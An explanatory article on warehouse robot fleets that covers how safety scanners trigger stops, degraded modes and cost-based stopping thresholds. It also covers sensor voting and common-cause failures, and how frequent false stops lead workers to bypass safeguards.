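# Stopping or degraded operation when robot fleets get uncertain sensor readings, and why false stops lead to bypass

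## What stopping, degraded operation and bypass mean

Autonomous mobile robots are driverless vehicles that carry goods around warehouses and factories, usually on floors where people also walk. Each robot senses its surroundings, mostly with laser scanners, and stops when something is in its way. Sometimes noisy, missing, late or contradictory sensor data make it unclear whether a hazard is present or where the robot is. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the robot will then stop, continue under tighter limits, or continue as normal. In a fleet, one cause can trigger this response in many robots at once. If robots stop needlessly too often, the people who work among them may switch the safeguard off or go back to moving the goods themselves.

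### From detection to restart

Suppose a robot is carrying a load down an aisle. Its safety laser scanner uses a rotating mirror to send out pulses of infrared light, and times each echo to measure the distance to whatever reflected it. A faint echo from a few metres ahead may come from a leg in dark trousers or from dust that somebody has just swept into the air. A safety scanner has to react to surfaces that return as little as 1.8% of the light, such as black trouser cloth. Hochleitner's *safeHDDM®* (2019), a paper for the scanner manufacturer SICK, explains that older analogue designs lose the ability to tell such cloth from dust as the dust thickens. Theo Jacobs of the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA wrote in Control Design's *How AMRs and AGVs collaborate with humans* (2022) that no safety sensor could yet reliably distinguish a robot, a human and an obstacle.

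The robot's reaction depends on where the echo comes from, not on what caused it. A protective field is the area around the robot in which a detected object triggers a halt. *Field switching and Personnel detection*, from the manual of the Danish robot manufacturer MiR, describes a field that lengthens as the robot speeds up, bends into turns and grows when the robot carries a payload. Engineers calculate the field's length from speed, reaction time and braking. Anything wider than about 70 mm inside the field sets off a protective stop, an automatic halt triggered by a safety sensor or a detected fault.

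Omron's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* describes the halt in the most detail. The robot first slows and looks for a way around the obstacle. If it cannot find one, the safety lasers trigger a stop, and the robot brakes at the maximum allowed rate, cuts power to its motors and engages its brakes. During a stop, a MiR robot's status lights turn red, and nobody can move it or send it on a mission.

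The robot then waits before moving again. MiR requires the field to be clear for at least two seconds. Omron also sets a minimum of two seconds, but counts from when the robot comes to rest. The difference hardly matters when a person steps across the aisle, but dust drifting in and out of the field can hold a MiR robot much longer because every new echo restarts the count.

If the field clears, the robot restarts without help. Omron's robot checks that it has room to manoeuvre and plans a detour, which may mean turning round. If it finds no path, the job fails and the robot waits for the fleet's central software to assign it another.

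MiR's *Types of stop* states that when the safety system detects a fault or the motor controls disagree, a person must fix the cause and press a Restart button. According to MiR's *Error handling*, a person must also step in when a robot loses its position or cannot reach its destination. The robot pauses and cancels its mission, and whoever clears the error must then check whether the load arrived. Some systems allow remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere supplies information the machine has requested or confirms its plan without driving it.

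An emergency stop, by contrast, happens when a person presses a red button, and someone then has to release the button and restart the robot. MiR warns against using the button for everyday halts, since a worn button may fail in an emergency. The term's meaning varies in the trade, and Hochleitner writes "emergency stop" for halts that a scanner triggers.

### Where uncertain readings come from

Dust in the air returns echoes, and dust on the scanner's window interferes with the detection of anything behind it. Static charge draws more particles to the window, according to MiR's *Periodic maintenance tasks for all users*, so dusty sites may have to clean it more often. Sunlight shining into the optics can hide a person's echo in background noise, so the scanner stops the machine in case someone is there undetected. SICK's manual for one of its outdoor scanners also lists fog, rain, insects,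 leaves and vibration from uneven floors, any of which can switch a machine off when nobody is in the protective field. A stop when no hazard is present is called a false stop.

SICK's remedies have drawbacks. Requiring an object to appear in more successive scans before the scanner reacts filters out stray particles but lengthens the response time. Another remedy is to make the protective field as small as possible, but laser scanners measure distance with some error, and DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, tells users to follow the manufacturer's instructions and add a margin for it. SICK's newer scanners send about 80,000 coded pulses per scan, compared with about 500 for older ones, and Hochleitner claims they resist dust and light far better. He is promoting the product, but even he does not recommend it for a sawmill without further measures.

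Glass and mirrors cause the opposite problem. Light passes through them or bounces away, so the scanner shows open floor where there is a wall. MiR's *General safety precautions* says its robot cannot reliably detect glass, reflective walls, open pits, descending stairs, forklift forks, or anything above or below the thin horizontal slice the scanner covers. Nothing in the data marks these readings as doubtful. MiR therefore tells customers to put up physical barriers, and some manufacturers add ultrasonic sensors, which detect clear objects that light-based sensors miss.

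A robot can also lose track of where it is, because it works out its position largely by matching sensor readings against a stored map, and the match can fail. Intel's *Robot Re-localization Package for ROS 2 Navigation* lists sensor glitches, disturbances in the surroundings and places that look alike as causes. Magazino's *ARC Tutorial "Relocalize robot" (second escalation)* adds outdated maps. A position error can defeat a safeguard as well as cause a stop. MiR's customers can draw forbidden zones on the map, and the company warns that a robot with a wrong position may drive into one.

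A robot can be more or less confident of its position, but its reaction is often all-or-nothing. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), known as VDA 5050, is a voluntary protocol from two German industry associations that lets robots of different makes take orders from one control system. Under this protocol, for example, a robot may report a localisation score between 0 and 1, but only for logging and display. A separate yes-or-no field governs its driving. Once the robot reports that it is not localised, it may not resume automatic driving.

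Sensors may also contradict each other when neither is broken. Vorwerk's *In the Kobold Robot app I'm getting the message Please clear path* describes a household robot vacuum that compares its laser scanner readings with a count of its wheel turns. The two don't match when a wheel lifts off the floor and spins in the air, and the robot has no third measurement of its movement to determine which is right.

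Finally, messages can arrive late or not at all. Warehouse robots communicate with their control system over wireless networks, and VDA 5050 allows for failed connections. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last point the control system released. If it has requested permission to enter a controlled zone and no reply arrives in time, it stays out.

### Three responses and two errors

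A designer can have the robot respond to any of these readings by continuing as normal, stopping, or entering a degraded mode, which means it keeps operating under tighter limits, such as lower speed, a smaller area or fewer tasks. Texas Instruments (2025), which makes radar chips, describes a warehouse robot that slows down and gives a warning when it detects something in an outer zone, and stops when it detects something in an inner zone. A machine-tending robot from RoboJob slows to 12% speed when it detects something in its outer zone, and coolant mist from an opened machine door can be enough to trigger this.

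The opposite error to a false stop is a missed hazard, a real hazard that the safety system does not respond to.

| Response | If the hazard is real | If there is no hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | The robot halts | False stop |
| Degraded mode | A slower robot, which needs less room to halt | Some lost time |
| Continue | Missed hazard | Nothing lost |

VDA 5050 contains all three responses, though VDA says not to treat the protocol as a safety standard. A site can require robots to hold permission for a certain zone, and it chooses beforehand whether a robot whose permission lapses inside the zone stops, continues on its path or evacuates. By default, the robot stops and reports an error. The protocol also grades errors by what the robot may still do. For the lowest grade, a warning such as a dirty laser scanner, the robot carries on with its order. For the highest grade, which includes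 lost localisation, the robot stands still and needs a person to intervene.

A robot keeps driving when its scanner window is slightly dirty, but when the window is severely contaminated, SICK's scanner switches off all its safety outputs and the machine halts. This is fail-safe design, in which a detected fault puts the machine into its safe state, the condition its designers chose for when it can no longer operate safely as normal. A warehouse robot's safe state is usually standing still with the brakes on, but the option to evacuate a zone exists because a robot sometimes shouldn't stay where it stopped. Engineers of automated cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle is designed to reach when it cannot continue its trip.

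Fail-operational design keeps a function running after a fault. An airliner that lands itself in fog carries spare autopilot channels, so one failure close to the ground does not end the landing. A warehouse robot with a second, independent way of finding its position could finish its trip after losing the first. The spare equipment has to be able to do the job alone. Two channels that only check each other are not enough, because a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel to trust, so the system usually stops.

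Both kinds of design depend on detecting the fault. A clean, healthy scanner pointed at a glass wall has no fault to detect.

### What a fleet adds

Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019) defines a fleet as two or more robots that operate in the same area under the same Fleet Manager, the software that handles maps, robot settings, the job queue and traffic. Omron requires this software wherever robots share space, partly because two of its robots misjudge the distance between them when they meet head-on, as each one's laser shines several inches into the slot that houses the other's. The Fleet Manager therefore sends each robot's position, size and planned path to the others over WiFi. Omron says this is not an interlocked safeguard and does not by itself guarantee against collisions, so the customer has to provide an interlocked safeguard.

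The robots share aisles, so a stopped robot blocks those behind it. Under VDA 5050, the central control is responsible for detecting and clearing these blockages. A robot that cannot reach a point on its route reports this and waits for instructions.

Robots in a fleet also share software and data. Under VDA 5050, only the central control may change or distribute the zones on the map, so that all robots work from the same version. A robot inside a blocked zone must stop and report an error. If an update mistakenly marked a busy aisle as blocked, every robot in that aisle that uses such zones would stop, even if its sensors were working correctly.

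Robots in a fleet also share surroundings. Low sun through an open loading door can dazzle several scanners in the same minute. When the network fails, each robot drives to its last released point and stops there. Scanners can also interfere with one another, because an older model cannot always distinguish its own pulse from that of a nearby scanner. A fleet halt occurs when many machines stop at about the same time for one shared cause.

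Recovering from a stop can take a lot of manual work. When a Magazino robot has lost its position, a person has to push it to a free charging station. Pio's *Robot has an unknown position and has stopped*, which covers robots that run on a storage grid, states that only specially trained users may enter the grid and move the robot. Either job is manageable for one robot, but if forty stop, someone has to repeat it for each of them unless the system offers a way to restart them together.

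### Bypass, abandonment and silent compensation

Bypass means deliberately making a safeguard ineffective. A technician who is tired of halts at one dusty corner might shrink the protective field there until the robot no longer reacts in time. Terms vary between sources. ANSI's summary of ISO 14119, an international standard for interlocks on machine guards, uses "defeat", Hochleitner uses "manipulation", and others use "tampering". Surveys of factory machinery have tried to measure how common bypass is.

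Some suspended safeguards are not bypasses in this sense, because the manufacturer planned the exception, limited it and told the customer what else must protect people meanwhile. Omron supplies a joystick whose trigger switches off the laser's detection zones while a trained operator drives the robot by hand. MiR's robots mute their protective fields when they dock, and MiR tells customers to mark docking areas on the floor and keep staff out of them.

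Abandonment, which researchers also call disuse, means no longer using automation that is available and working. A shift supervisor who leaves the robots on their chargers and sends people out with pallet jacks has abandoned the robots, even though all their safeguards remain intact.

Silent compensation happens when automation corrects for a fault or an uncertain reading without alerting the people who work with it. Suppose one of a robot's wheels wears down and the robot begins to pull left. Its software steers slightly right to compensate, and the robot keeps to its lane for weeks. Nobody orders a new wheel until the correction reaches its limit and the robot stops.

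## How to calculate when a halt is worth its cost

Stopping a robot delays work whether or not anyone is in the aisle, while continuing does harm only if the robot hits somebody. A designer can compare the two by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability, adding the results for each response, and choosing the response with the lowest total, known as the expected cost. The worked examples use round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not measurements from a warehouse.

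### Two thresholds for three responses

Let p be the probability, given the reading, that a person is in the robot's path, and let H be the harm of a collision, in the same units as lost time. A robot that continues as normal has an expected loss of pH. In degraded mode, it loses time d and, if someone is there, still does a share r of the harm, so its expected loss is d + prH. A robot that stops has a loss of s. For now, assume that a stopped robot harms nobody.

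Comparing these costs two at a time gives the whole rule:

- Degraded mode beats continuing when p > d / (H(1 − r)).
- Stopping beats degraded mode when p > (s − d) / (rH).
- Degraded mode has a use only if d < (1 − r)s. Otherwise the robot should go straight from continuing to stopping, at p = s/H.

If H = 1,000,000, r = 0.1, d = 1 and s = 20, the robot should slow down once the chance that a person is present exceeds 1 in 900,000, and stop once it exceeds about 1 in 5,300.

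| Chance that a person is there | Cost of continuing | Cost of degraded mode | Cost of stopping | Cheapest response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 20 | Continue |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 | Degraded mode |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11 | 20 | Degraded mode |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 101 | 20 | Stop |

Without a degraded mode, this robot would have to stop whenever the probability of a hazard exceeded 1 in 50,000. A degraded mode removes some of those false stops by letting it creep past when the probability is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,300. The robot also slows down at lower probabilities that it would otherwise ignore, which protects against some hazards.

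The value of degraded mode depends mostly on r. If slowing down only halves the harm, the range in which degraded mode is cheapest shrinks to between 1 in 500,000 and about 1 in 26,000. A slow robot may also hold up a line of others, and if that raises d, the cost of slowing, to 18, the range disappears.

*A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) gives a road example in which the middle response, slowing down, is attractive. An automated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph, and a parked van hides two people waiting there from the car's sensors. Stopping for every parked van would be impractical, but slowing down limits the damage if someone steps out.

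The formula for the second threshold applies only if a stopped robot harms nobody. If stopping leaves a share q of the harm, the threshold becomes (s − d) / ((r − q)H). This grows without limit as q approaches r, so a robot that is as dangerous stopped as it is crawling should not stop.

The rule resembles Chow's rule (1970) in pattern recognition, which applies to a classifier that may answer yes, answer no or withhold its answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and withholding costs c, the classifier should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and withhold in between. With c = 0.2, it withholds when the probability is between 20% and 80%. If c is more than half the cost of an error, the classifier should never withhold, just as a robot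 should never use a degraded mode that costs too much.

Chow's version treats both errors as equally bad, which a robot designer would not do. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends it to unequal costs, provided that an error costs more than withholding a decision and withholding costs more than a correct answer. The robot's costs meet this condition, with degraded mode as the withheld decision. With a person in the aisle, stopping costs 20, degraded mode 100,001 and continuing 1,000,000. In an empty aisle, stopping costs 20, degraded mode 1 and continuing 0.

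Under Chow's rule, a classifier with c = 0.2 makes the same choice at a probability of 0.88 as at 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Its estimate only has to be on the correct side of that threshold. Likewise, a robot's estimate of p only has to fall in the correct one of three ranges, which makes p easier to estimate in practice.

### From a probability to a sensor setting

A laser scanner reports echoes rather than a probability, so the designer has to decide how strong or persistent an echo must be before the robot reacts. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted, covers how to set that cut-off.

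Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use eye pressure and glaucoma to illustrate the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. They suppose that healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A pressure between 10 and 40 could come from either, so any cut-off in that range produces errors. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but alarms more healthy people. In their breast-cancer example, a more lenient cut-off raises detection from 80% to 95% of cancers, but also raises false alarms from 20% to 50% of healthy women. Only evidence that overlaps less between the two groups can reduce both errors at once.

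The best cut-off is the one with the highest expected value, which depends on how common the condition is and on the payoff of each outcome. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the standard formula for this value. It multiplies the payoff of each of the four outcomes (correct detection, miss, false alarm, correct rejection) by its probability and adds the results.

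For a robot that can only stop or continue, the peak is easy to find. Let a be the base rate, the share of ambiguous events in which a person really is there. The robot should stop when the reading is at least

((1 − a) / a) × s / (H − s)

times as likely to come from an occupied path as from an empty one. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same costs as before, this works out at about 0.02. The robot should therefore stop even for a reading that is nearly 50 times more typical of an empty aisle than of a person. That sounds extreme, but it is the same rule as before: combined with the base rate, a ratio of 0.02 means a 1 in 50,000 chance that somebody is there, which is s/H.

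A degraded mode requires a second cut-off. Swets and colleagues note that a doctor choosing among several graded actions might likewise set two or three cut-offs on one probability. The robot may creep instead of stopping only if a reading is about 5 times more typical of an empty aisle than of an occupied one, and may continue at full speed only if it is about 900 times more typical.

The base rate differs across a building. In a remote aisle where people cause only 1 in 10,000 ambiguous events, the same echo is less likely to come from a person, and each cut-off rises about tenfold. A single setting for the whole site will stop robots too often in the remote aisles or too rarely beside the packing tables.

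### Why most stops are false

Suppose again that 1 ambiguous event in 1,000 involves a person. The sensor detects 99.9% of people and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty aisles. Out of a million events, 1,000 involve a person, and the robot stops for 999 of them. The other 999,000 involve nobody, and the robot stops for 19,980 of those. The robot therefore stops 20,979 times, and 1 in 21 of those stops is for a person.

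The sensor in this example misses only one person in a thousand and ignores 98% of the dust, yet someone working beside the robot sees about twenty false stops for each real one. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, reached the same conclusion analytically about warnings in cars. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms can be genuine, even when the system detects nearly all of them and seldom raises a false alarm.

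Better detection barely changes the ratio. If the sensor caught every person, there would be 1,000 real stops instead of 999. To make half the stops real, the designer would have to cut false alarms from 2% of empty aisles to 0.1%. Keeping people out of the aisles, a sensible safety measure, makes the ratio worse. If a person is behind only 1 event in 10,000, about 1 stop in 200 is real, and the false-alarm rate has to fall tenfold to get back to 1 in 21.

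These stops are still justified under the cost rule. A 1 in 21 chance of a person is about 250 times the threshold for stopping, and stopping would be justified even if only 1 in 5,000 stops were real. But the rule counts only the 20 units of time lost to each false stop. It leaves out how twenty false stops in a shift affect a worker's willingness to tolerate another, an effect researchers have measured in laboratory experiments on false alarms.

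Of the 979,021 events in this example that trigger no alarm, one involves a person. That rate is slightly below the 1 in 900,000 at which the robot should slow down, so continuing at full speed is narrowly justified. If detection fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, two of these events would involve people, and the robot should slow down for every ambiguous reading, including those the sensor had dismissed.

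### Voting among sensors

Designers often add sensors to reduce errors, then decide how many must agree before the machine stops. Process-safety engineers, who design automatic shutdown systems for oil, gas and chemical plants, have studied this choice for decades. They call a false stop a spurious trip.

*Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes three events. A spurious operation is one component acting without cause, a spurious trip is the safety system carrying out its function without cause, and a spurious shutdown is the process halting. In a warehouse, these might be one scanner signalling an obstacle that isn't there, one robot braking for it, and an aisle coming to a standstill. Voting is meant to keep a spurious operation from causing a spurious trip.

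A channel is a sensor with its own signal path. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance, f, of signaling a hazard in an empty aisle and a 1% chance, m, of missing a real one. If channels err independently, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | False stops | Missed hazards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel alone | f = 1% | m = 1% |
| One of two must signal | 2f − f² = 1.99% | m² = 0.01% |
| Two of two must signal | f² = 0.01% | 2m − m² = 1.99% |
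| Two of three must signal | 3f² − 2f³ = 0.03% | 3m² − 2m³ = 0.03% |

Letting either of two scanners stop the robot cuts missed hazards a hundredfold but nearly doubles false stops. Requiring both to agree does the reverse. Two-of-three voting produces fewer missed hazards and fewer false stops than a single scanner, so it is attractive where the designer can afford three scanners.

The symmetry holds generally. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, states that a system needing k of its n channels to perform its safety function behaves, with respect to spurious trips, like one needing n − k + 1 of n. It can still protect people after n − k channels fail dangerously, and it can keep running when k − 1 channels act without cause. A two-of-four system, for instance, tolerates two dangerous failures and one spurious one.

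How much weight a designer gives false stops depends partly on how they are classified and counted. According to the same slides, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes a spurious activation as a safe failure because it puts the equipment in its safe state. OREDA, an offshore reliability database, classes it as critical because it interrupts production. Lundteigen (2007) describes PDS, a method from the Norwegian oil industry that counts both the time when protection is unavailable and the production lost to false activations.

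A halt can do harm beyond lost production. Lundteigen and Rausand's list includes stress on equipment, extra danger during the restart, and loss of confidence in the safety system after repeated false alarms. All of these belong in s in the cost rule, so a designer who enters only the minutes of lost transport will set s too low.

### When channels fail together

The voting figures assume that errors in different channels are independent. But two scanners of the same model on the same robot are exposed to the same dust and depend on the same person to clean them, so they can fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define a common cause failure as several failures with a shared cause, and warn that these can undo the benefit of redundancy.

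The widely used beta-factor model allows for this. It splits each channel's failures into a share β that affects all the channels at once and a remainder that affects each one independently. With β at 15%, missed hazards rise from 0.01% to about 0.16% in a one-of-two system and from 0.03% to 0.17% in a two-of-three system. The two-of-three system's false stops rise just as much if the same share of false signals is common to all three channels. Both systems still outperform a single scanner, but by far less than in the first calculation.

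Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated β in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, discussed the failures with operating staff, and classified them as independent or shared. They suggest a β of 15% for fire and gas detectors, compared with 7% in a 2013 industry handbook, and 12% for shutdown valves, compared with 5%. The results varied a great deal between sites, and some sites had no shared failures for certain kinds of equipment.

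This field study has many records, but it covers dangerous failures that went undetected until a test or a real demand, not false stops. Lundteigen and Rausand caution that the two kinds of failure may need different values of β. For example, a valve that is stuck open cannot close when it should, but sticking will never make it close by accident. So 15% is only a reasonable figure to try in a calculation about robots.

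Lundteigen and Rausand also give a formula for how often a voting system trips without cause. For two of three channels, the rate due to spurious signals from the channels themselves is approximately

6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

where λ is the rate at which one channel signals without cause and T is the average time it takes to repair. Suppose each channel does this once in 1,000 hours and takes an hour to put right. With β at zero, the system would trip about once in 167,000 hours. With β at 10%, it trips about once in 9,500 hours, and the shared causes account for 95% of those trips. A fourth or fifth scanner of the same kind would not help much with that part.

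Even this formula omits false demands, which are important for robots and which Lundteigen and Rausand count separately. In a false demand, working sensors react to something real that isn't the hazard it seems to be, such as a reflection of the sun that sets off a fire detector. Dust in front of a robot is a false demand because no channel has failed, and three identical scanners will usually all vote to stop. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, a later paper, identifies weaknesses in the existing formulas for trip rates and proposes new ones, so designers should treat the results as estimates.

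A majority vote of three channels can even be wrong more often than a single channel, if a shared condition makes each channel wrong more than half the time. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes three AI reviewers that vote on whether tasks are unsafe. A fault in the observations that all the reviewers relied on raised the vote's failures from 0.4% to 99.6% of 450 unsafe tasks. The two individual reviewers for whom the paper lists results failed on 93% and 96%. The same formula applies to a vote among laser scanners, and thick dust could have a similar effect on false stops.

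Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a laser scanner and an ultrasonic sensor, are less likely to fail together. But if either one can stop the robot, adding the second sensor also adds a second source of false stops.

### One attendant and 200 robots

Stops are a burden mainly when they need a person, because staff are scarce. If each robot in a fleet of 200 has one false stop every 20 hours, and each stop needs four minutes of somebody's attention, the fleet produces 10 false stops an hour. These take up 40 minutes, or two thirds of one attendant's time.

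If stops happen at random, a robot waits an average of about four minutes for the attendant. The wait grows much faster than the number of stops. A 35% increase, to 13.5 stops an hour, keeps the attendant busy 90% of the time and raises the average wait to 18 minutes.

At three times the original rate, the attendant can't keep up. Thirty robots stop each hour and the attendant restarts 15, so the queue grows by 15 an hour, or slightly less in practice because a robot waiting for help cannot stop again. After two hours, 30 robots are waiting, and the next one to stop will wait two hours. If the rate then returns to normal, the attendant can reduce the backlog by only five robots an hour and needs six hours to clear it. A second attendant would only match the rate of stops, with no slack for a quarter of an hour in which more robots stop than average.

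Averages can also hide a fleet halt. If one shared cause stops all 200 robots once every 20 hours, each robot still has one false stop per 20 hours and the attendant is still busy two thirds of the time. But the attendant now needs 13 hours and 20 minutes to clear all 200 stops, so some robots wait that long. Requests for remote assistance from robotaxis in San Francisco backed up in this way.

The queue affects the cost rule because s includes the time a robot waits for help. If a backlog raises s from 20 to 200, the threshold for stopping moves from 1 in 5,300 to about 1 in 500, and robots following the rule would creep past readings that would have halted them before the backlog. A designer may well refuse to let a protective stop depend on how busy the attendant is. In that case the site has to reduce false stops, hire more attendants or find a safe way to restart many robots together.

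### How little bypass it takes

So far the safeguard has always been switched on. Suppose that people have bypassed it for a share b of the dangerous encounters, and that it misses a share m of the rest. The unprotected share is then

b + (1 − b)m

Suppose an improved sensor misses 0.1% of hazards instead of 1%. If nobody bypasses either version, the share of hazard encounters left unprotected falls tenfold. But if the new version annoys people enough that they bypass it in 0.9% of encounters, the unprotected share is back at about 1%. At 5% bypass, it rises to about 5.1%, five times the old sensor's share without bypass.

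Even a perfect sensor, with m at zero, would raise the break-even bypass share only to 1%, the old miss rate. The lower the old miss rate, the less bypass it takes to cancel out the benefit of an upgrade.

The danger is greatest when the upgrade causes more false stops. Adding a second scanner, with either one able to stop the robot, cuts missed hazards from 1% to 0.01% but nearly doubles false stops. If the extra stops lead people to bypass the scanners in just under 1% of encounters, the second scanner makes the site no safer. The formula doesn't predict whether people will react that strongly, which has to be studied through experiments and surveys.

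The share b refers to encounters between robots and people, not to robots. Two robots out of 200 are 1% of the fleet, but if they work beside the packing tables, they might account for 5% of encounters. People have most reason to bypass a safeguard where it stops the robot most often, and some of those places will be busy with people. However, shrinking a protective field still leaves some protection, so counting every such case as fully unprotected overstates the loss.

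### Which inputs are hard to measure

The easiest inputs to get come from records that a site already keeps or could start keeping. Fleet software can log how often robots stop and for how long, and a supervisor can time how long an attendant takes to restart one. The site can estimate the direct costs of slowing and stopping from the transport jobs that robots complete late. The rate of false stops is a little harder to measure, because someone has to find out what caused each stop, and by the time they look, dust in the air may have cleared or a person may have walked away.

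The probability p is much harder to estimate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that costs are usually unknown too. The robot only needs to place p in the right range, but the ranges in the example begin at one in several hundred thousand, and a site would need an enormous number of carefully labelled events to check an estimate that small.

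Missed hazards usually go unrecorded unless someone gets hurt or reports a near miss. Testers can stage hazards by putting dummies or test objects in a robot's path. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor misses no more than 0.1% of these hazards, they would need about 3,000 independent trials with no misses. The result would cover dust or dark clothing only if the trials included them.

Setting the harm H requires judging what an injury is worth, and collisions range from a bruise to a death. The designer has to average the harm before calculating a threshold. If half of all collisions cost 100,000 and half cost 1,900,000, the average is 1,000,000 and a robot without a degraded mode should stop at 1 in 50,000. Calculating a threshold for each kind of collision and averaging the two gives about 1 in 9,500, which is far too lax. Lynn and colleagues point out the same effect in signal detection,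 where averaging the best cut-offs for different costs does not give the best cut-off for the average cost.

An error in H matters less when there is a good degraded mode. Changing H moves both thresholds by the same factor, so in the example the upper threshold is always 171 times the lower one. A reading with a 1 in 70,000 chance that a person is present calls for degraded mode whether a collision costs 100,000 or 10 million. Errors in r matter more than errors in H because r determines how far apart the thresholds are.

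Some engineers avoid probabilities altogether. Bagschik and colleagues assessed their pedestrian crossing qualitatively, using the worst case, and derived the requirement that the car approach at an adequate speed. This method suits hazards that nobody has counted, and the designer doesn't have to invent a value for p. But any parked van or pallet could hide a worst case, so the method cannot by itself show when a robot has stopped too often. The requirement for an "adequate" speed also leaves open how to trade speed against harm, which Bagschik and colleagues intend the vehicle to decide while driving.

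The bypass share b may be the hardest term to measure. Workers who have disabled a safeguard have good reason not to mention it, and they can restore it before an inspection. Fleet software might record that someone changed a protective field, but it can't count how many people then walked in front of that robot.

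## How degraded modes are built, and where stopping is itself unsafe

Under the cost rule, a degraded mode is worth having only if slowing down prevents most of the harm and loses little time. How much a robot must slow down depends on the room it needs to stop. For machines near people, engineers calculate that room with a formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated part of that specification (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). Both documents deal mainly with robot arms. Driverless trucks are covered by ISO 3691-4, but the stopping calculation is the same for them.

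### The separation distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest gap allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out its terms, which the designer adds together:

- **The person's travel** is how far someone walks toward the robot while it reacts and brakes.
- **The robot's travel before braking** is its speed multiplied by its reaction time.
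- **The braking distance** runs from the start of braking to standstill.
- **The intrusion distance** is how far a hand or foot can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- **The person's position uncertainty** comes from the sensor's measurement error.
- **The robot's position uncertainty** is the error in the robot's knowledge of where it is.

If nothing measures a person's speed, designers assume 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). For an arm that reacts and stops in a tenth of a second, this adds only 0.16 m to the required separation distance. A mobile robot takes longer to stop, so the distance the person walks in that time can be most of the required separation.

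Late readings, like inaccurate ones, increase the distance a robot must keep from a worker, so *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) includes the detection delay when calculating that distance. If a robot moving at 1.5 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s are heading towards each other, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.31 m.

The two uncertainty terms allow for error in a measured position, so they don't protect a person the sensor has failed to detect.

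### Turning uncertainty into a speed limit

Suppose a robot is approaching something that stands still, so the person's travel drops out. Let v be the robot's speed, T its reaction time, a its deceleration, and Z all the remaining allowances together. The robot then needs a distance of

vT + v²/(2a) + Z

At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s, a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² and 0.1 m of uncertainty, this comes to 0.45 + 0.75 + 0.1 = 1.3 m. Now suppose that dust raises the uncertainty to 0.5 m while only 1.3 m is free. At full speed the robot would need 1.7 m. Instead of stopping, it can solve the formula for speed, where D is the free distance:

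v = √((aT)² + 2a(D − Z)) − aT

The answer is about 1.16 m/s. At that speed, a 30 m stretch of aisle takes 26 seconds instead of 20.

| Uncertainty, with 1.3 m free | Highest speed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 1.34 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.16 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.73 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.26 m/s |
| 1.3 m or more | Stop |

The permitted speed falls slowly at first and then steeply, so a degraded mode is most useful while the uncertainty is moderate.

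*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the corresponding solution for a person walking toward the robot. With the same figures and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the robot needs 3.38 m of free distance to move at full speed. If the uncertainty then rises to 0.5 m while the free distance is 3.38 m, the robot can continue at 1.33 m/s. It has to keep recalculating that speed because the free distance shrinks as the person approaches.

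### Switching protective fields

A safety scanner usually stores a set of protective fields rather than stretching one continuously. The designer divides the robot's speed range into bands and calculates a field for the top speed of each. With the figures above, a robot moving at up to 0.5 m/s needs a field of 0.33 m, one at up to 1 m/s needs 0.73 m, and one at up to 1.5 m/s needs 1.3 m.

A robot that is speeding up must switch to the longer protective field before it enters the faster speed band, and a robot that is braking must keep the longer field until its measured speed has dropped. If the longer field would contain a rack leg, the robot would stop as soon as it switched, so the planning software has to keep it in the slower band until it has passed the rack. A wrong speed measurement is dangerous because it can make the robot use a field that is too short.

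Many installations also surround the protective field with a warning field, where a detection only slows the robot, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes.

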